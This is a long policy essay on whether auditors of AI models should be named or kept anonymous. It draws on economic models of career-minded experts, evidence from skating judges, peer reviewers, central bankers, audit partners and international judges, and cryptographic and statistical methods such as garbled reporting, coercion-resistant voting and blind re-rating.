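Saying "flawed" is never worse for an auditor's reputation than saying "sound", and sometimes it is much better. An auditor who found nothing would therefore gain by reporting a flaw, so honest reporting can't last, and auditors end up giving the same verdict whatever they find. That verdict is right half the time, and the public learns nothing about which auditors are competent.

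If the public learns only whether each auditor was right, and not what she said, it will put the probability that she is able at 3/5 if she was right and 1/3 if she was wrong. (Prat's manuscript prints 2/5 for the second figure, but it must be 1/3 for the two to average to the starting probability of 1/2, weighted by how often auditors are right and wrong.) An auditor then does best by being right as often as possible, which means reporting what she found. Verdicts are right 5/8 of the time, and a record of accuracy begins to separate able auditors from poor ones.

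Visible verdicts do this damage only when one finding is much better evidence of skill than the other. If able auditors gave false alarms on no more than a quarter of sound models, Prat's condition for honest reporting would hold even if their verdicts were public. The public could then learn more about each auditor without the auditors becoming less honest. Naming is therefore safer where experts get fair credit for finding nothing. Testing AI models may not be such a field, because an auditor who reports a dramatic weakness looks skilled, while one who reports none may not have looked hard.

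Prat also considers a case where the public sees only some of the consequences. An auditor who misreports to look clever risks being proved wrong. The less often the public learns the consequences, the smaller that risk, and the less the public can see of her verdicts without encouraging her to misreport. Prat notes that Sweden, which has perhaps the strongest freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out. By then voters can begin to judge the results as well.

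Prat's evidence from practice is weaker. An earlier study found that American pension funds earned less on shares than mutual funds did, even though professionals with large stakes watch the pension funds. Investors in mutual funds mostly look at yearly returns, whereas pension sponsors ask managers to explain their strategy. Prat says only that this is consistent with his model, and the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

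The model also explains why promises of secrecy are hard to keep. Once an auditor has given her verdict, the public always gains by seeing it, because it learns more about her. The harm comes earlier, when she expects the public to see her verdict. Anyone who reviewed for ICLR before the OpenReview leak now has less reason to trust a promise of secrecy.

### When the experts sit on a panel

Secret voting can also distort a panel's decisions. Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, models committee members who want to improve their reputations and finds that secrecy strengthens any bias in the voting rule. When votes are secret, the public can judge each member only by the committee's decision. If a reform requires a large majority, members then vote against it more often than they otherwise would.

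As a rough illustration, suppose a panel of five auditors votes in secret and needs four votes to pass a model. If the panel passes a dangerous model, the public knows that at least four of the five were responsible. If it wrongly fails a safe one, as few as two may have been. A member worried about her reputation can more easily hide her part in a fail, so she leans towards failing the model, which the rule already favours.

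Publishing the votes removes this effect, and Levy finds that open committees are more likely to accept reforms. That favours naming if the committee was too cautious. But she also finds that secrecy with the right voting rule can produce better decisions than openness. A companion article, *Decision–making procedures for committees of careerist experts* (Levy, 2007), describes the opposite danger, in which members who vote in public conceal their private views and take account of popular sentiment. An institution that opens or closes its votes without considering its majority rule may therefore replace one distortion with another.

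Outside money changes the comparison again, and the size of the panel matters. *Committees and Special Interests* (Felgenhauer and Grüner, 2008) studies committees whose members each hold some of the relevant information while interest groups try to influence them. In an open committee, a member can earn favour with a dishonest vote even when it doesn't affect the result, whereas in a closed committee the vote helps or harms the member only when it decides the result.

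Suppose each auditor who is seen voting to pass a model can expect $50,000 of later work from its developer. Each also stands to lose $200,000 if an unsafe model passes, and thinks each colleague is equally likely to vote either way. On a panel of three, an auditor's vote decides the result half the time, so voting to pass an unsafe model costs her $100,000 on average. That is more than the later work is worth, so she refuses. On a panel of 21, her vote decides the result only about 18% of the time, so the average cost falls to about $35,000 and she gains by voting to pass the model.

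If the votes are hidden and the developer has to base payment on the panel's result, an auditor's vote to pass the model earns her the $50,000 only when it decides the result, and only then does it cost her $200,000. The loss is larger than the payment, so she votes to fail the model however large the panel is. For this reason, Felgenhauer and Grüner find cases where adding members improves decisions only if the committee meets in private.

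In the paper's model, a competitor's money does not offset the developer's in an open committee, and limiting what rival interest groups can see may still reduce their influence.

### Figure skating hides its judges, then names them again

Figure skating has tried both named and anonymous judging. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge said that her national federation had pressed her to favour the Russian pair. The scandal led the International Skating Union (ISU) to hide which judge gave which mark. In 2004 the ISU adopted a new scoring system, with 43 of 54 votes, and kept the marks anonymous. Sportcal reports that the secrecy was meant to reduce the risk of outside influence on judges.

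Zitzewitz (2014), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, tested whether the change worked. He could no longer see which marks a skater's compatriot had given, so he measured how much better skaters did when a judge from their own country sat on the panel. This "compatriot-judge effect" includes both the judge's own favouritism and any votes the judge won by trading with colleagues. According to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*, his data covered 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002, when judges' identities were public, and 23 events from 2002 to 2004.

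Zitzewitz found that the effect grew slightly after the reforms, so secrecy failed to do what the ISU wanted, at least in those two years. The increase is harder to attribute to secrecy, because the ISU also changed how judges scored performances and how it combined their marks into a result. Science News reports that Zitzewitz does blame secrecy and recommends publishing every judge's scores in a database that independent researchers could search for signs of corruption.

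Hiding the marks in skating may have achieved so little because national federations chose the judges, and a federation that has chosen a loyal judge doesn't need to check every mark she gives. In a newspaper article summarised in Dartmouth's *Ski Jumping Gets Olympic Judging Right* (2014), Zitzewitz compares skating with ski jumping, where judges also favour their compatriots. He finds that ski jumping's international federation, which selects the judges for events such as the Olympics, chooses the least biased ones. Skating's national federations chose the most biased.

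This also weakens the simplest argument for naming. While skating marks were public, national federations could read them too, and a biased record seems to have helped a judge's career. Publicity did affect judges, but many of them depended on federations that wanted bias.

The ISU was slow to end anonymous judging. The United States, Greece and Russia proposed doing so at its 2014 congress in Dublin, but the proposal failed despite winning a majority, according to Around the Rings' *ISU Upholds Election Changes* (2021). Associated Press' *ISU rejects proposals to amend age limits* (2014) notes that critics considered the judging system complicated and open to corruption, and that a disputed Russian victory at that year's Olympics had revived this complaint.

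In 2016 the members voted to drop anonymity. Ottavio Cinquanta, the union's outgoing president, opposed this because he feared that collusion would return, according to the Associated Press article *Jan Dijkema elected president of International Skating Union*. The 2016 change is a cleaner test of secrecy than the original reform, which came with a new scoring system. The union has since taken an interest in the kind of statistical checks Zitzewitz wanted. At its June 2026 congress, the ISU says, a firm presented a data-based analysis of judges' performance.

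### What reviewers do when they have to sign

Scientific journals have tested signed reviews in randomised trials, which avoid the main weakness of the skating evidence. If a journal randomly assigns reviewers to sign or stay anonymous, it can be fairly confident that any difference between the groups comes from the signature.

*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen et al., 1999) reports a randomised trial of naming reviewers at the medical journal *BMJ*. The journal sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers, one of whom was randomly chosen to be named to the paper's authors. Editors who didn't know which reviewer had been named rated the reviews from 1 to 5. Named reviewers averaged 3.09 and anonymous ones 3.06, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two groups also took about the same time and made similar recommendations.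 The clearest effect was on willingness to review, as 35% of those asked to be named declined, compared with 23% of the others.

Walsh and colleagues (2000) obtained a more favourable result in *Open peer review*, a trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. They asked reviewers whether they would sign their reviews, and 76% agreed. They then randomly assigned 408 manuscripts to signed or unsigned review by those who had agreed. Signed reviews were better and more courteous, and took longer to write. Reviewers who signed were also more likely to recommend publication.

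That last finding could mean that signing made reviewers fairer, or that it made them reluctant to offend the authors. We can't tell which from the trial, because nobody knew which papers deserved to be published. The trial also left out the quarter of reviewers who refused to sign, who may have had the most to fear from signing. A junior scientist reviewing a powerful professor's paper is likely to refuse, and her critical review may be the one an editor most needs.

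Showing a signed review to a larger audience seems to change little. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) reports a second *BMJ* trial, run when the journal's reviewers already signed their reports. The researchers told one group that their reviews might also appear online. Across 471 manuscripts, this made no significant difference to review quality, although reviewers in that group spent an average of 25 minutes longer on their reviews. Of 1,039 reviewers approached, 55% declined to take part, a high rate even for busy doctors.

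In *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior in five scholarly journals*, Bravo and colleagues (2019) examined 9,220 submissions and 18,525 reviews from before and during a pilot in which Elsevier put reviews online but let reviewers choose whether to be named. Publication had no significant effect on reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations or their speed. Only 8.1% agreed to reveal their identity. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the journals could have hidden an effect, but reviewers were clearly far more willing to let strangers read their reasoning than to put their names to it.

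The trials suggest that naming reviewers improves reviews slightly or not at all and makes reviewers harder to find. They measured how good reviews looked to editors, which rewards thoroughness and tact, but a thorough and tactful review can still miss an error that ruins the paper. The trials also used ordinary submissions, where few authors had a lot of money at stake, so they provide little evidence about naming reviewers who are under serious pressure.

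### Central bankers on the record

In Prat's model, experts conform when others can see what they do. In other models of experts with careers to protect, being watched also makes them work harder. An unplanned change at the US central bank allowed Prat and two colleagues to look for both effects. The bank's interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), had long taped its meetings so that staff could write the minutes. Most members believed that no full record survived. In late 1993 they learned that staff had kept transcripts, and the committee agreed to publish them after a delay of five years.

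In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to sort by topic what members said in meetings held while Alan Greenspan was chairman. They looked at whether newer members changed more after 1993 than experienced ones, because a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the transcripts with the effects of everything else that changed in those years. Newcomers have weaker reputations and longer careers ahead of them, so they should care more about what a transcript will show.

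Both predicted effects appeared. When members took turns to describe the state of the economy, newcomers began to cover more topics and cite more figures, as well-prepared people do. In the discussion of what to do about interest rates, they joined in less and kept closer to the subjects Greenspan raised. To weigh one effect against the other, Hansen and colleagues measured whether other members later talked about the topics a member had raised. By that measure newcomers became more influential, which suggests that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm of conformity.

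This study is about the best evidence on naming experts who sit on a panel, but influence is an indirect measure. A well-prepared newcomer could lead the whole committee towards a mistake, and the study doesn't show that interest-rate decisions improved. The committee already published each member's vote by name, and the transcripts added who made each argument. The study is therefore a better guide to publishing an auditor's deliberations than to publishing her verdict.

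### Partners who sign the accounts

Financial auditors, like AI auditors, are usually paid by the company they examine. For a long time the public saw only the audit firm's name, but Britain began requiring the lead partner to sign the report in their own name for financial years ending from April 2009.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Audit Partner Signature*, compared British companies' accounts before and after audit partners had to sign their reports by name. After the change, companies made fewer of the unusual accounting adjustments that managers can use to make profits look better, and were less likely to narrowly meet an earnings target. Auditors more often issued qualified reports, which record reservations about the accounts. Audit fees also rose, perhaps because partners did more work or charged for the risk to their reputations.

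All this fits the argument for naming. But the rule took effect during a financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be strict and companies had less profit to exaggerate. Carcello and Li checked their results against companies that the rule didn't cover, which helps only to the extent that the crisis affected both groups alike.

The United States followed in 2017, requiring audit firms to name the lead partner in a form that anyone can look up. Cunningham and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, compared changes at affected companies with changes in several control groups. They found little sign that naming partners had improved audits in the rule's first period. American partners may have had less room to improve because they already faced regulatory inspections and the threat of lawsuits. Writing a name in a form may also feel less personal than signing the report itself.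 Or the British improvement may have owed more to the crisis than to the signature.

Naming carried little extra risk of pressure in either country. The audited company is best placed to apply pressure, and it always knows which partner leads its audit, so it could already complain about a strict one or ask for a replacement. Publication gave new information only to investors. Naming a journal reviewer is different because the authors then learn whom to resent. AI companies that host embedded evaluators already know who they are, so in this respect the companies resemble audited companies more than authors.

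### Judges who want another term

Evaluators may be able to withstand being named if nobody who dislikes their verdicts can take away their jobs. Dunoff and Pollack (2017) develop this idea for international courts in *The Judicial Trilemma*. They argue that a court can fully have at most two of three qualities people want from it. The first is independence, which lets judges decide without fear or favour. The second is accountability, which for Dunoff and Pollack depends largely on whether states can decline to reappoint judges. The third is transparency, meaning that outsiders can tell how each judge voted.

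A judge whose votes are public and who needs a government's support for another term has a reason to please that government. The court can remove the reason by hiding the votes or by ruling out another term. Named votes should therefore be safest where nobody can dismiss or reappoint the judge. Dunoff and Pollack examine four courts:

| Court | Can a judge serve another term? | Does it publish votes by name? | What it mainly gives up |
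|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights, since 2010 | No, one term of nine years | Yes | Accountability |
| International Court of Justice | Yes, after nine years | Yes | Independence |
| Court of Justice of the European Union | Yes, after six years | No | Transparency |
| World Trade Organization's Appellate Body | Once, after four years | No | Mostly transparency |

The European Court of Human Rights fits the claim best. Its judges publish their dissents by name, and they used to serve renewable six-year terms. European governments replaced these with a single nine-year term to strengthen the judges' independence, but kept the named votes. The reform shows that governments took seriously the danger that judges would change their votes to keep their seats. It doesn't show how many had done so, and the interviews with judges that Dunoff and Pollack partly rely on can't establish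 that either.

A single term also leaves some pressure in place. A judge who leaves the court at 55 may want a professorship or a ministerial post at home, and her government can look up how she voted on its cases. A single term best protects judges who will retire afterwards or whose next employer has no interest in the verdicts.

The Appellate Body is the most awkward of the four cases. Its members could serve a second term, and the rules kept their individual opinions anonymous, which should have protected them. But in 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member. It couldn't point to his votes, so it objected to decisions by the three-member panels he had sat on. It later blocked all new appointments, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear appeals.

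Secret votes did not protect the Appellate Body's members from a state willing to punish the whole panel, since the rules let any one member state block an appointment. Judges at the Court of Justice of the European Union are better protected, because they sit in many combinations and each government controls only its own nomination. This supports the claim about tenure but casts doubt on secret voting as a substitute for it. An auditor whom a developer hires one job at a time is worse off than any of these judges, because the developer alone decides after each verdict whether to hire her again.

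Secure tenure, however, weakens the argument that naming lazy and biased evaluators improves their verdicts. Naming was supposed to work by penalising bad verdicts, and the main penalty most evaluators face is the loss of future work. A judge whom nobody can dismiss or reappoint is free to vote honestly under her own name, but also carelessly. The only pressure left is her concern for her reputation, and in Prat's model that concern is enough to make an expert ignore what she has found.

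## Ways to check judgements without exposing the judge

An institution can let outsiders check its evaluators' verdicts without revealing who gave each one. A statistician can use individually unreliable records to estimate how many evaluators thought a model was unsafe, and a cryptographer can prove that a count of verdicts is correct without revealing any individual verdict. Other methods need no mathematics, such as asking someone to repeat part of an evaluator's work without knowing the original verdict.

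### Adding errors on purpose

Survey researchers met this problem early, because people often lie when an interviewer asks about crime or drug use. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed *randomised response*, in which chance decides part of the answer. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. The respondent rolls a die that the interviewer can't see. If it lands on 1 or 2, she says "yes" whatever the truth, and otherwise she answers honestly. Her "yes" proves nothing about her, but the interviewer knows that about a third of respondents had to say "yes" and can correct the total.

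The method fails if respondents ignore the die. A worker who fears her manager may say "no" even when the die requires a "yes". The more people do this, the more likely any remaining "yes" is to be genuine, until nobody dares to give one. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) concludes that where people fear retaliation, randomised response is strategically equivalent to asking directly. The method can even do worse. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments and finds that the noise could make people worry that an innocent answer would look like an admission. Some of the resulting estimates were lower than those from direct questions.

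In *hard garbling*, the evaluator reports what she found, and the recording system, rather than the evaluator, then changes some of the reports at random. Because of this deliberate error, a single *garbled report* doesn't prove what its author said.

Suppose 100 evaluators examine a model and 10 of them report "unsafe". The system leaves those 10 reports alone, but records each "safe" report as "unsafe" with probability 0.2. About 18 of the other 90 evaluators therefore also appear as "unsafe", which makes 28 in all. If the true share is *s*, the expected recorded share is 0.2 + 0.8*s*. An analyst who sees only the 28% can work backwards:

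(0.28 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.10

The analyst recovers the true 10% without learning who made any of the reports. If a developer obtains one record marked "unsafe", the probability that the evaluator gave that judgement is only 10/28, or about 36%.

Garbling gives the public a less precise estimate. If the 100 evaluators are a random sample from a larger group, the standard error of the estimated share is 3 percentage points without garbling and about 5.6 with it. The institution would need 350 evaluators to bring the error back down to 3 points.

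The system can make the estimate more precise by choosing exactly 20 of the 100 evaluators in advance and recording them as "unsafe" whatever they report. The number of forced records is then known, and chance affects only how many of the 10 genuine "unsafe" reports fall among them. By the formula of Boudreau and colleagues, the standard error in estimating how many of these 100 people reported "unsafe" drops from 4.7 points to 1.5. However, fixed quotas protect evaluators less if the records leak. If a developer knows that the system forces exactly one record on a panel of five and sees three marked "unsafe", it knows that at least two are genuine.

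### Threats become expensive, bribes don't

Garbling makes a threat hard to sustain even when everyone obeys it. Suppose the developer threatens to blacklist anyone whose report is recorded as "unsafe". Even if all 100 evaluators give in and report "safe", the system records about 20 of their reports as "unsafe". The developer must then either punish about 20 people who did what it wanted or show that its threat was empty.

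*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models the general problem with three people: an authority who can intervene against misconduct, a person who may misbehave, and an informant who has seen what happened but fears retaliation. If every complaint leads to an intervention, and nothing else does, the wrongdoer can infer from an intervention that the informant complained. He can then target his threats precisely, and informants stop talking. To keep hearing from them, the authority has to make its interventions depend less closely on complaints.

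This defence depends on the person making threats being reluctant to hurt evaluators who obey. An evaluator who reports "unsafe" raises the chance that her record shows "unsafe" from 20% to 100%. If the developer really will blacklist everyone with such a record, the threat is still four-fifths as strong as it would be without the defence.

Garbling in one direction also gives no protection against bribes for the opposite verdict. Only an evaluator who reported "safe" can have a "safe" record, so the record proves that a bribed evaluator complied. A developer that pays for such records has to offer each evaluator a quarter more, because a "safe" report is recorded as "safe" only four times in five. But it also pays only four times in five, so its expected cost stays the same. If the system turned a fifth of "unsafe" reports into "safe" as well, the expected cost of a bribe would rise by a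 third, and the standard error in the example would rise to about 7.3 points.

### Garment workers and their supervisors

The best field test of garbling concerned harassment at work. Boudreau and colleagues surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They randomly chose which workers to question directly and which to question with garbling. Interviewers told the garbling group that a "yes" would always stay a "yes", but that the system would record at least one in every five responses as "yes". After correcting for the forced answers, the researchers compared how many workers in each group reported mistreatment by their supervisor in the past year:

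| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it under the standard survey | Increase with garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points |

Reports of physical and sexual harassment nearly quadrupled. Two other changes, chatting with workers first to build trust and not asking which team they belonged to, had no clear effect.

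Garbling is harder to understand than a direct question, so some workers may have said "yes" out of confusion. The researchers asked two comprehension questions, and about 9% of the garbling group got at least one wrong. When they counted all of those workers as a "no", the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points. They also asked everyone directly whether a supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. The two groups answered alike, which suggests the garbling group hadn't become more willing to complain about everything.

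The script also told the garbling group that the system made it "safe to report an issue", so workers may have responded to that reassurance as much as to the mechanism. Boudreau and colleagues suggest testing this with a version that forces only one response in 100. The experiment also ran once, before workers or supervisors had time to learn from experience. However, Chassang and Zehnder found in the laboratory that hard garbling outperformed direct questions, and they concluded in a 2019 working paper that it should keep working after people have learned how to respond to it.

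The workers also had to trust the interviewers, who heard their real answers. One interviewer did not follow the procedure for entering garbled responses, and the researchers discarded all 101 interviews that person conducted.

Garbled data can support decisions about a group. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, the researchers told the firm that dismissing every offending manager would be very costly and that changing managers' behaviour might cost less. Boudreau and colleagues think a single garbled complaint could justify sending a manager to a training course, but not dismissing him. They also assume that nobody complains falsely, but an evaluator paid by a competitor could call a safe model unsafe at little risk, because they would have the same deniability as an honest evaluator.

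In AI work, garbling would probably suit questions about pressure better than questions about models. A regulator could ask 10,000 contract raters whether anyone had told them to favour a client's product, with a random one in five made to answer "yes" regardless. If the true share were 10%, the standard error of the estimate would be just over half a percentage point, and a "yes" on a rater's record would not prove that she had complained.

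Adding random errors to the record can't protect a lone auditor who gives a single verdict without making that verdict too unreliable to act on. The public and the developer see the same record, so errors frequent enough to hide her verdict from the developer also hide it from the public. Random errors cancel out only across many records. Suppose each "safe" verdict has a 20% chance of being recorded as "unsafe". After correcting for these errors, the estimated share of evaluators who reported "unsafe" is 100% if the single record is "unsafe", and (0 − 0.2)/0.8, or −25%, if it is "safe". A panel of five has nearly the same problem, since one extra false "unsafe" moves the estimate by 25 points. If the auditor publishes her reasons, anyone who reads them will also know her verdict.

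### Ballots that are worthless to a briber

A voting system has to count every vote correctly, so it can't add errors. It has to hide who cast each vote and still let people check the count. Suppose our five auditors vote by computer. Each auditor's software encrypts her vote together with a random number, so that two identical votes look different. The encrypted ballots appear on a public board, where each auditor can check that hers is present. The officials who count the votes publish a mathematical proof that the result matches the ballots. Several officials usually hold parts of the decryption key, so none of them can read a ballot alone. Giustolisi, Rakeei and Lenzini point out in *Anamorphic Voting* that this protection fails if all of these officials collude.

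Rao can still sell his vote in this system, because the random number his software used to encrypt it works as a receipt. He gives the number to the developer, who encrypts "pass" with it, finds an identical ballot on the board, and pays him.

A *receipt-free* voting system gives Rao no way to prove how he voted, even if he wants to. Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra introduced the idea in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections* (1994). In their scheme, an official prepares two encrypted ballots, one for each answer, and tells the voter in a private booth which is which. Random checks make it hard for the official to mislead her. She casts one ballot but never learns the random number used to encrypt it, so she can later tell a briber that the ballots were the other way round, and he can't check. The details are easy to get wrong, and in 2000 Martin Hirt and Kazue Sako showed that Benaloh and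 Tuinstra's version with several officials did leave voters with a receipt.

Someone who threatens a voter can ask for more than proof after the event. He can demand her login, stand over her while she votes, or order her not to vote. *Coercion resistance* is the property of a voting system in which a person under threat can appear to obey while voting freely. Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson set out a way to achieve it in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005), using fake credentials. If the developer threatened Lindqvist, it would work like this:

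1. When Lindqvist registers, she privately receives a secret code, her credential, which she needs to cast a valid vote.
2. She invents a second code. Nobody else can tell it from a real one.
3. The developer's agent orders her to vote to pass. She does so in front of him with the fake code, or simply gives it to him.
4. Later, when she is alone, she votes to fail with the real code.
5. After voting closes, the officials shuffle the ballots so that nobody can trace them. They compare the codes with the list of genuine ones while both are still encrypted, discard the ballots with fake codes, and publish proofs that they did each step correctly.

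Lindqvist needs to register without the agent present, have some time alone before the deadline, and send her ballot through a channel that hides where it came from, and enough of the officials have to be honest. The method suits large electorates better than small panels. If the board shows six ballots from five auditors and the officials discard one, an agent who threatened only Lindqvist can guess what she did. The officials could prevent this by adding dummy ballots, but a unanimous result would still reveal her vote.

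A simpler defence is to let people vote again, as Estonia's internet voting system does. It counts only a voter's latest electronic ballot, or their paper ballot if they cast one. If auditors could do the same, an auditor under threat could submit the judgement demanded of her and change it later. This fails if the person threatening her can find out that she submitted twice, or can watch her until the deadline.

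### Why a fully public count leaves a receipt

These systems all require some part of the process to be private. Benoît Chevallier-Mames and colleagues explained why in *On Some Incompatible Properties of Voting Schemes* (2010). They showed that a system can't be both receipt-free and *universally verifiable* (anyone can confirm the result from public information) unless voters have some private channel to the officials or to one another.

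Suppose that everything Rao receives during the election is public. His ballot then depends only on that public information, his vote and the random numbers he chose. If he gives the developer his vote and his random numbers, it can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the ballot on the board. To cheat the developer, Rao would need to find other random numbers that turn a vote to fail into the same ballot. But if such numbers existed, the ballot would be consistent with both "pass" and "fail", and the public couldn't confirm from the board which of them the officials should have counted. So if everyone can check the count from the board, Rao can also prove his vote to the developer.

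This argument fails if Rao has a private channel, such as a booth, a sealed letter or registration in person, because Rao can lie about what came through it. The result therefore still allows secret voting with a publicly checked count, but only if part of the process uses a channel that a briber can't read. An embedded evaluator who votes on a laptop supplied by the company she is judging may well have no such channel.

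An institution can also let fewer people check the count. The Estonian system offers two levels of audit, according to Giustolisi and colleagues. In a complete audit, the auditor sees all the data, including every signed ballot, and can learn whether a particular voter voted more than once, which increases the risk of coercion. In a partial audit, the auditor sees only ballots without signatures. This protects voters better, but the auditor cannot check the steps before officials removed the signatures.

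Giustolisi and colleagues also consider what a voter can do if every official is dishonest and the authorities control all communication. Suppose the officials counting our panel's votes all answer to the developer, but an outside regulator has published an encryption key. Lindqvist casts a ballot that the officials decrypt as "pass". Her software would normally pick a random number for the ballot, but this time it calculates the number from her true verdict and the regulator's key. The officials see an ordinary ballot, but the regulator can try each possible verdict until one reproduces it, and so learn that she meant "fail".

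The hidden message doesn't change the official count, so the model still passes. Lindqvist also needs software that lets her control the random number, which the authorities might forbid. Giustolisi and colleagues show how the trick could work in four existing voting systems, including Estonia's, but leave a formal treatment of its security for later work.

### A coordinator who can't miscount but can talk

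In 2019 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a voting system called Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, or MACI. Voters must trust a single official to keep their votes secret, but they don't have to trust that official to count them honestly. The system stores the encrypted votes on a blockchain, a shared public record that nobody can alter unnoticed.

Each voter registers a digital key and uses it to sign her votes. She encrypts her messages so that only the official, known as the coordinator, can read them. She can also send an encrypted message that replaces her key with a new one. After that, votes signed with the old key don't count, but only the coordinator can tell them from valid votes. Suppose the developer has bribed Rao to vote to pass. Rao replaces his key, signs a vote to pass with the old one, and shows it to the developer. He then votes honestly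 with the new key. The developer can't tell whether Rao had already replaced his key, so the signed vote doesn't prove how he voted.

When voting ends, the coordinator decrypts the messages, applies the key changes, and counts the valid votes. It publishes the total with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the coordinator followed the rules but doesn't reveal any vote. If the coordinator left out a message or changed the count, the proof would fail.

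The coordinator can still read every vote and could sell that information to the developer. It could also refuse to publish a result. If the developer ran the vote, MACI would protect the count but give the auditors no protection from the developer. Dividing the coordinator's key among several organisations would help, provided they didn't collude.

Voters must also trust whoever registers the keys to admit only eligible people, once each. This matters most for public rankings such as Chatbot Arena. Neither MACI nor any other receipt-free system would stop a person who controls hundreds of accounts, because he casts the votes himself and needs no receipts. Rao could also sell his key outright. If he hands it over before he has used it, the developer can replace it before he does and shut him out.

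### How many verdicts it takes to know an alias

Institutions that judge AI systems can give evaluators pseudonyms and publish each pseudonym's record. This is much easier than building a cryptographic voting system, which most of them are unlikely to do and some would gain little from doing. Contributors to Community Notes, the fact-checking feature of the social network X, rate notes under pseudonyms in this way, including some notes written by AI systems.

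The public needs a long record to tell whether an auditor who passes every model is lazy or has happened to examine only good ones. Suppose careful auditors pass 70% of the models they examine, and Haas, under the alias Heron, has passed every one. A careful auditor would have a 17% chance of the same record after five audits and a 4% chance after nine. Nine passes in a row looks suspicious for one auditor, but if the public is watching 100 careful auditors, about four of them will have that record by luck. After 20 audits, each careful auditor's chance of a perfect record is below one in 1,000.

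A long record also makes an alias easier to link to a person. Suppose each audit uses five auditors drawn at random from a pool of 50, and the developer knows from travel plans or gossip that Haas took part in three particular audits. The alias Heron appears in all three, and there is about a 97% chance that no other alias does, so the developer can almost certainly tell that Heron is Haas.

A trusted body could reduce this risk by publishing a summary, such as "Heron has passed 20 of 20 models", instead of a list of audits. Outsiders could still spot an auditor who passes every model, but they couldn't tell whether he favoured one developer, and they would have to trust that the summary was accurate.

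### Sealing the verdict and delaying the name

Evaluators often come under pressure after they have made up their minds but before their verdicts are final. During the OpenReview leak, only reviewers who could still change their scores were worth bribing. A panel can shorten the time between decision and final verdict by having its members seal their verdicts and open them together.

A computer can seal a verdict without anyone having to guard it. Paper envelopes would also work, but someone would have to keep them safe. Okafor writes "fail" and a long random number in a file. Her software calculates a *hash* of the file, a short code that would change completely if she altered a single character. She publishes the hash. Once all five auditors have done this, they publish their files, and anyone can recalculate the hashes to confirm that nobody changed a verdict. Without the random number,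 the developer could calculate the hashes for "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched.

Sealing shows that Okafor didn't change her verdict after a late phone call or copy a senior colleague's. It doesn't stop anyone from pressuring her before she seals it, and she could show the developer her file early to prove what she decided. An auditor who regrets her verdict might also refuse to open it, so the panel needs a rule for missing files or a third party that keeps copies.

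In a related method, an *information escrow*, a third party holds a complaint unopened until someone else complains about the same person. This appeals to people who don't want to be the first to speak. The Bangladesh survey suggests that many complaints would stay unopened. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that supervisors had threatened at least one of the surveyed workers in 72% of teams, but that only 17% of those teams had a second victim willing to report it. A complaint from an auditor who worked alone at a developer might also stay unopened.

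Delaying the publication of names reduces pressure by making a promised bribe less credible. No court will enforce a bribe, so if the auditors' names and votes appear five years after the verdict, Rao has to believe that the developer will still exist, still care and still pay. If there is a 20% chance each year that one of these stops being true, his chance of getting the money is 0.8 to the power of five, or about 33%, and the developer must offer about three times as much to compensate. The delay weakens threats for the same reason.

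Prat's model suggests that naming auditors does least harm once the public knows whether the verdict was right, and a delay also gives the public time to find out. But the public can't remove a bad auditor in the meantime, and five years is a long time in AI development. The delay also doesn't help if Rao privately proves on the first day how he voted. It protects a young auditor least, because the companies she judged may still be hiring when her name comes out.

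### Splitting the list of names

A regulator that holds the names and votes can look for corrupt auditors immediately, but outsiders need a way to check the regulator. The regulator could publish totals that identify nobody, such as how many auditors it has investigated and how often auditors with a past tie to a developer voted to pass that developer's models. If auditors with such ties passed 95% of models and others passed 70%, the public would know that the difference needed explaining.

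The regulator could also divide the key to the list of names among, say, a court, a professional body and itself, as with the decryption key in an election, so that no one could read a name unless at least two of them agreed. An official who wanted a model released then couldn't quietly look up who had opposed it. This would slow investigations, though, and routinely comparing each auditor's votes would require either permission every time or a stable alias for each auditor.

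### Second opinions on a random sample

Another way to check verdicts is *blind re-rating*, in which a second evaluator judges a random sample of items without knowing the first evaluator's identity or verdicts. The public learns how often the two evaluators agree without needing to know their names.

Having a second rater repeat some items is a powerful check on raters who make thousands of small judgements. Suppose careful raters agree with a second rater on 75% of pairs of answers, while a rater who picks at random agrees on 50%. With ten repeated items, the vendor learns little, because luck alone can move the agreement rate by 16 points. With 100, the typical error is 5 points or less, so the vendor can distinguish the random rater from the careful ones. If the vendor repeats 5% of the work, it will have 100 repeated items after a rater has made 2,000 judgements.

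Re-rating is weaker against an evaluator who sells only one verdict. If 5% of verdicts are re-rated, a second evaluator will probably never see the one that was sold. An auditor who cares only about money will then take a bribe unless the penalty for being caught is more than 20 times the bribe, and the penalty must be higher still if re-rating sometimes misses a bought verdict. Auditing a whole AI model again is also slow and expensive, but regulators can repeat selected measurements, as re-inspectors did when checking pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

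The second evaluator must be free of the pressure that affected the first. If a vendor tells all its raters that the client likes flattering answers, they will agree with one another and all be wrong, so high agreement shows only that raters are consistent.

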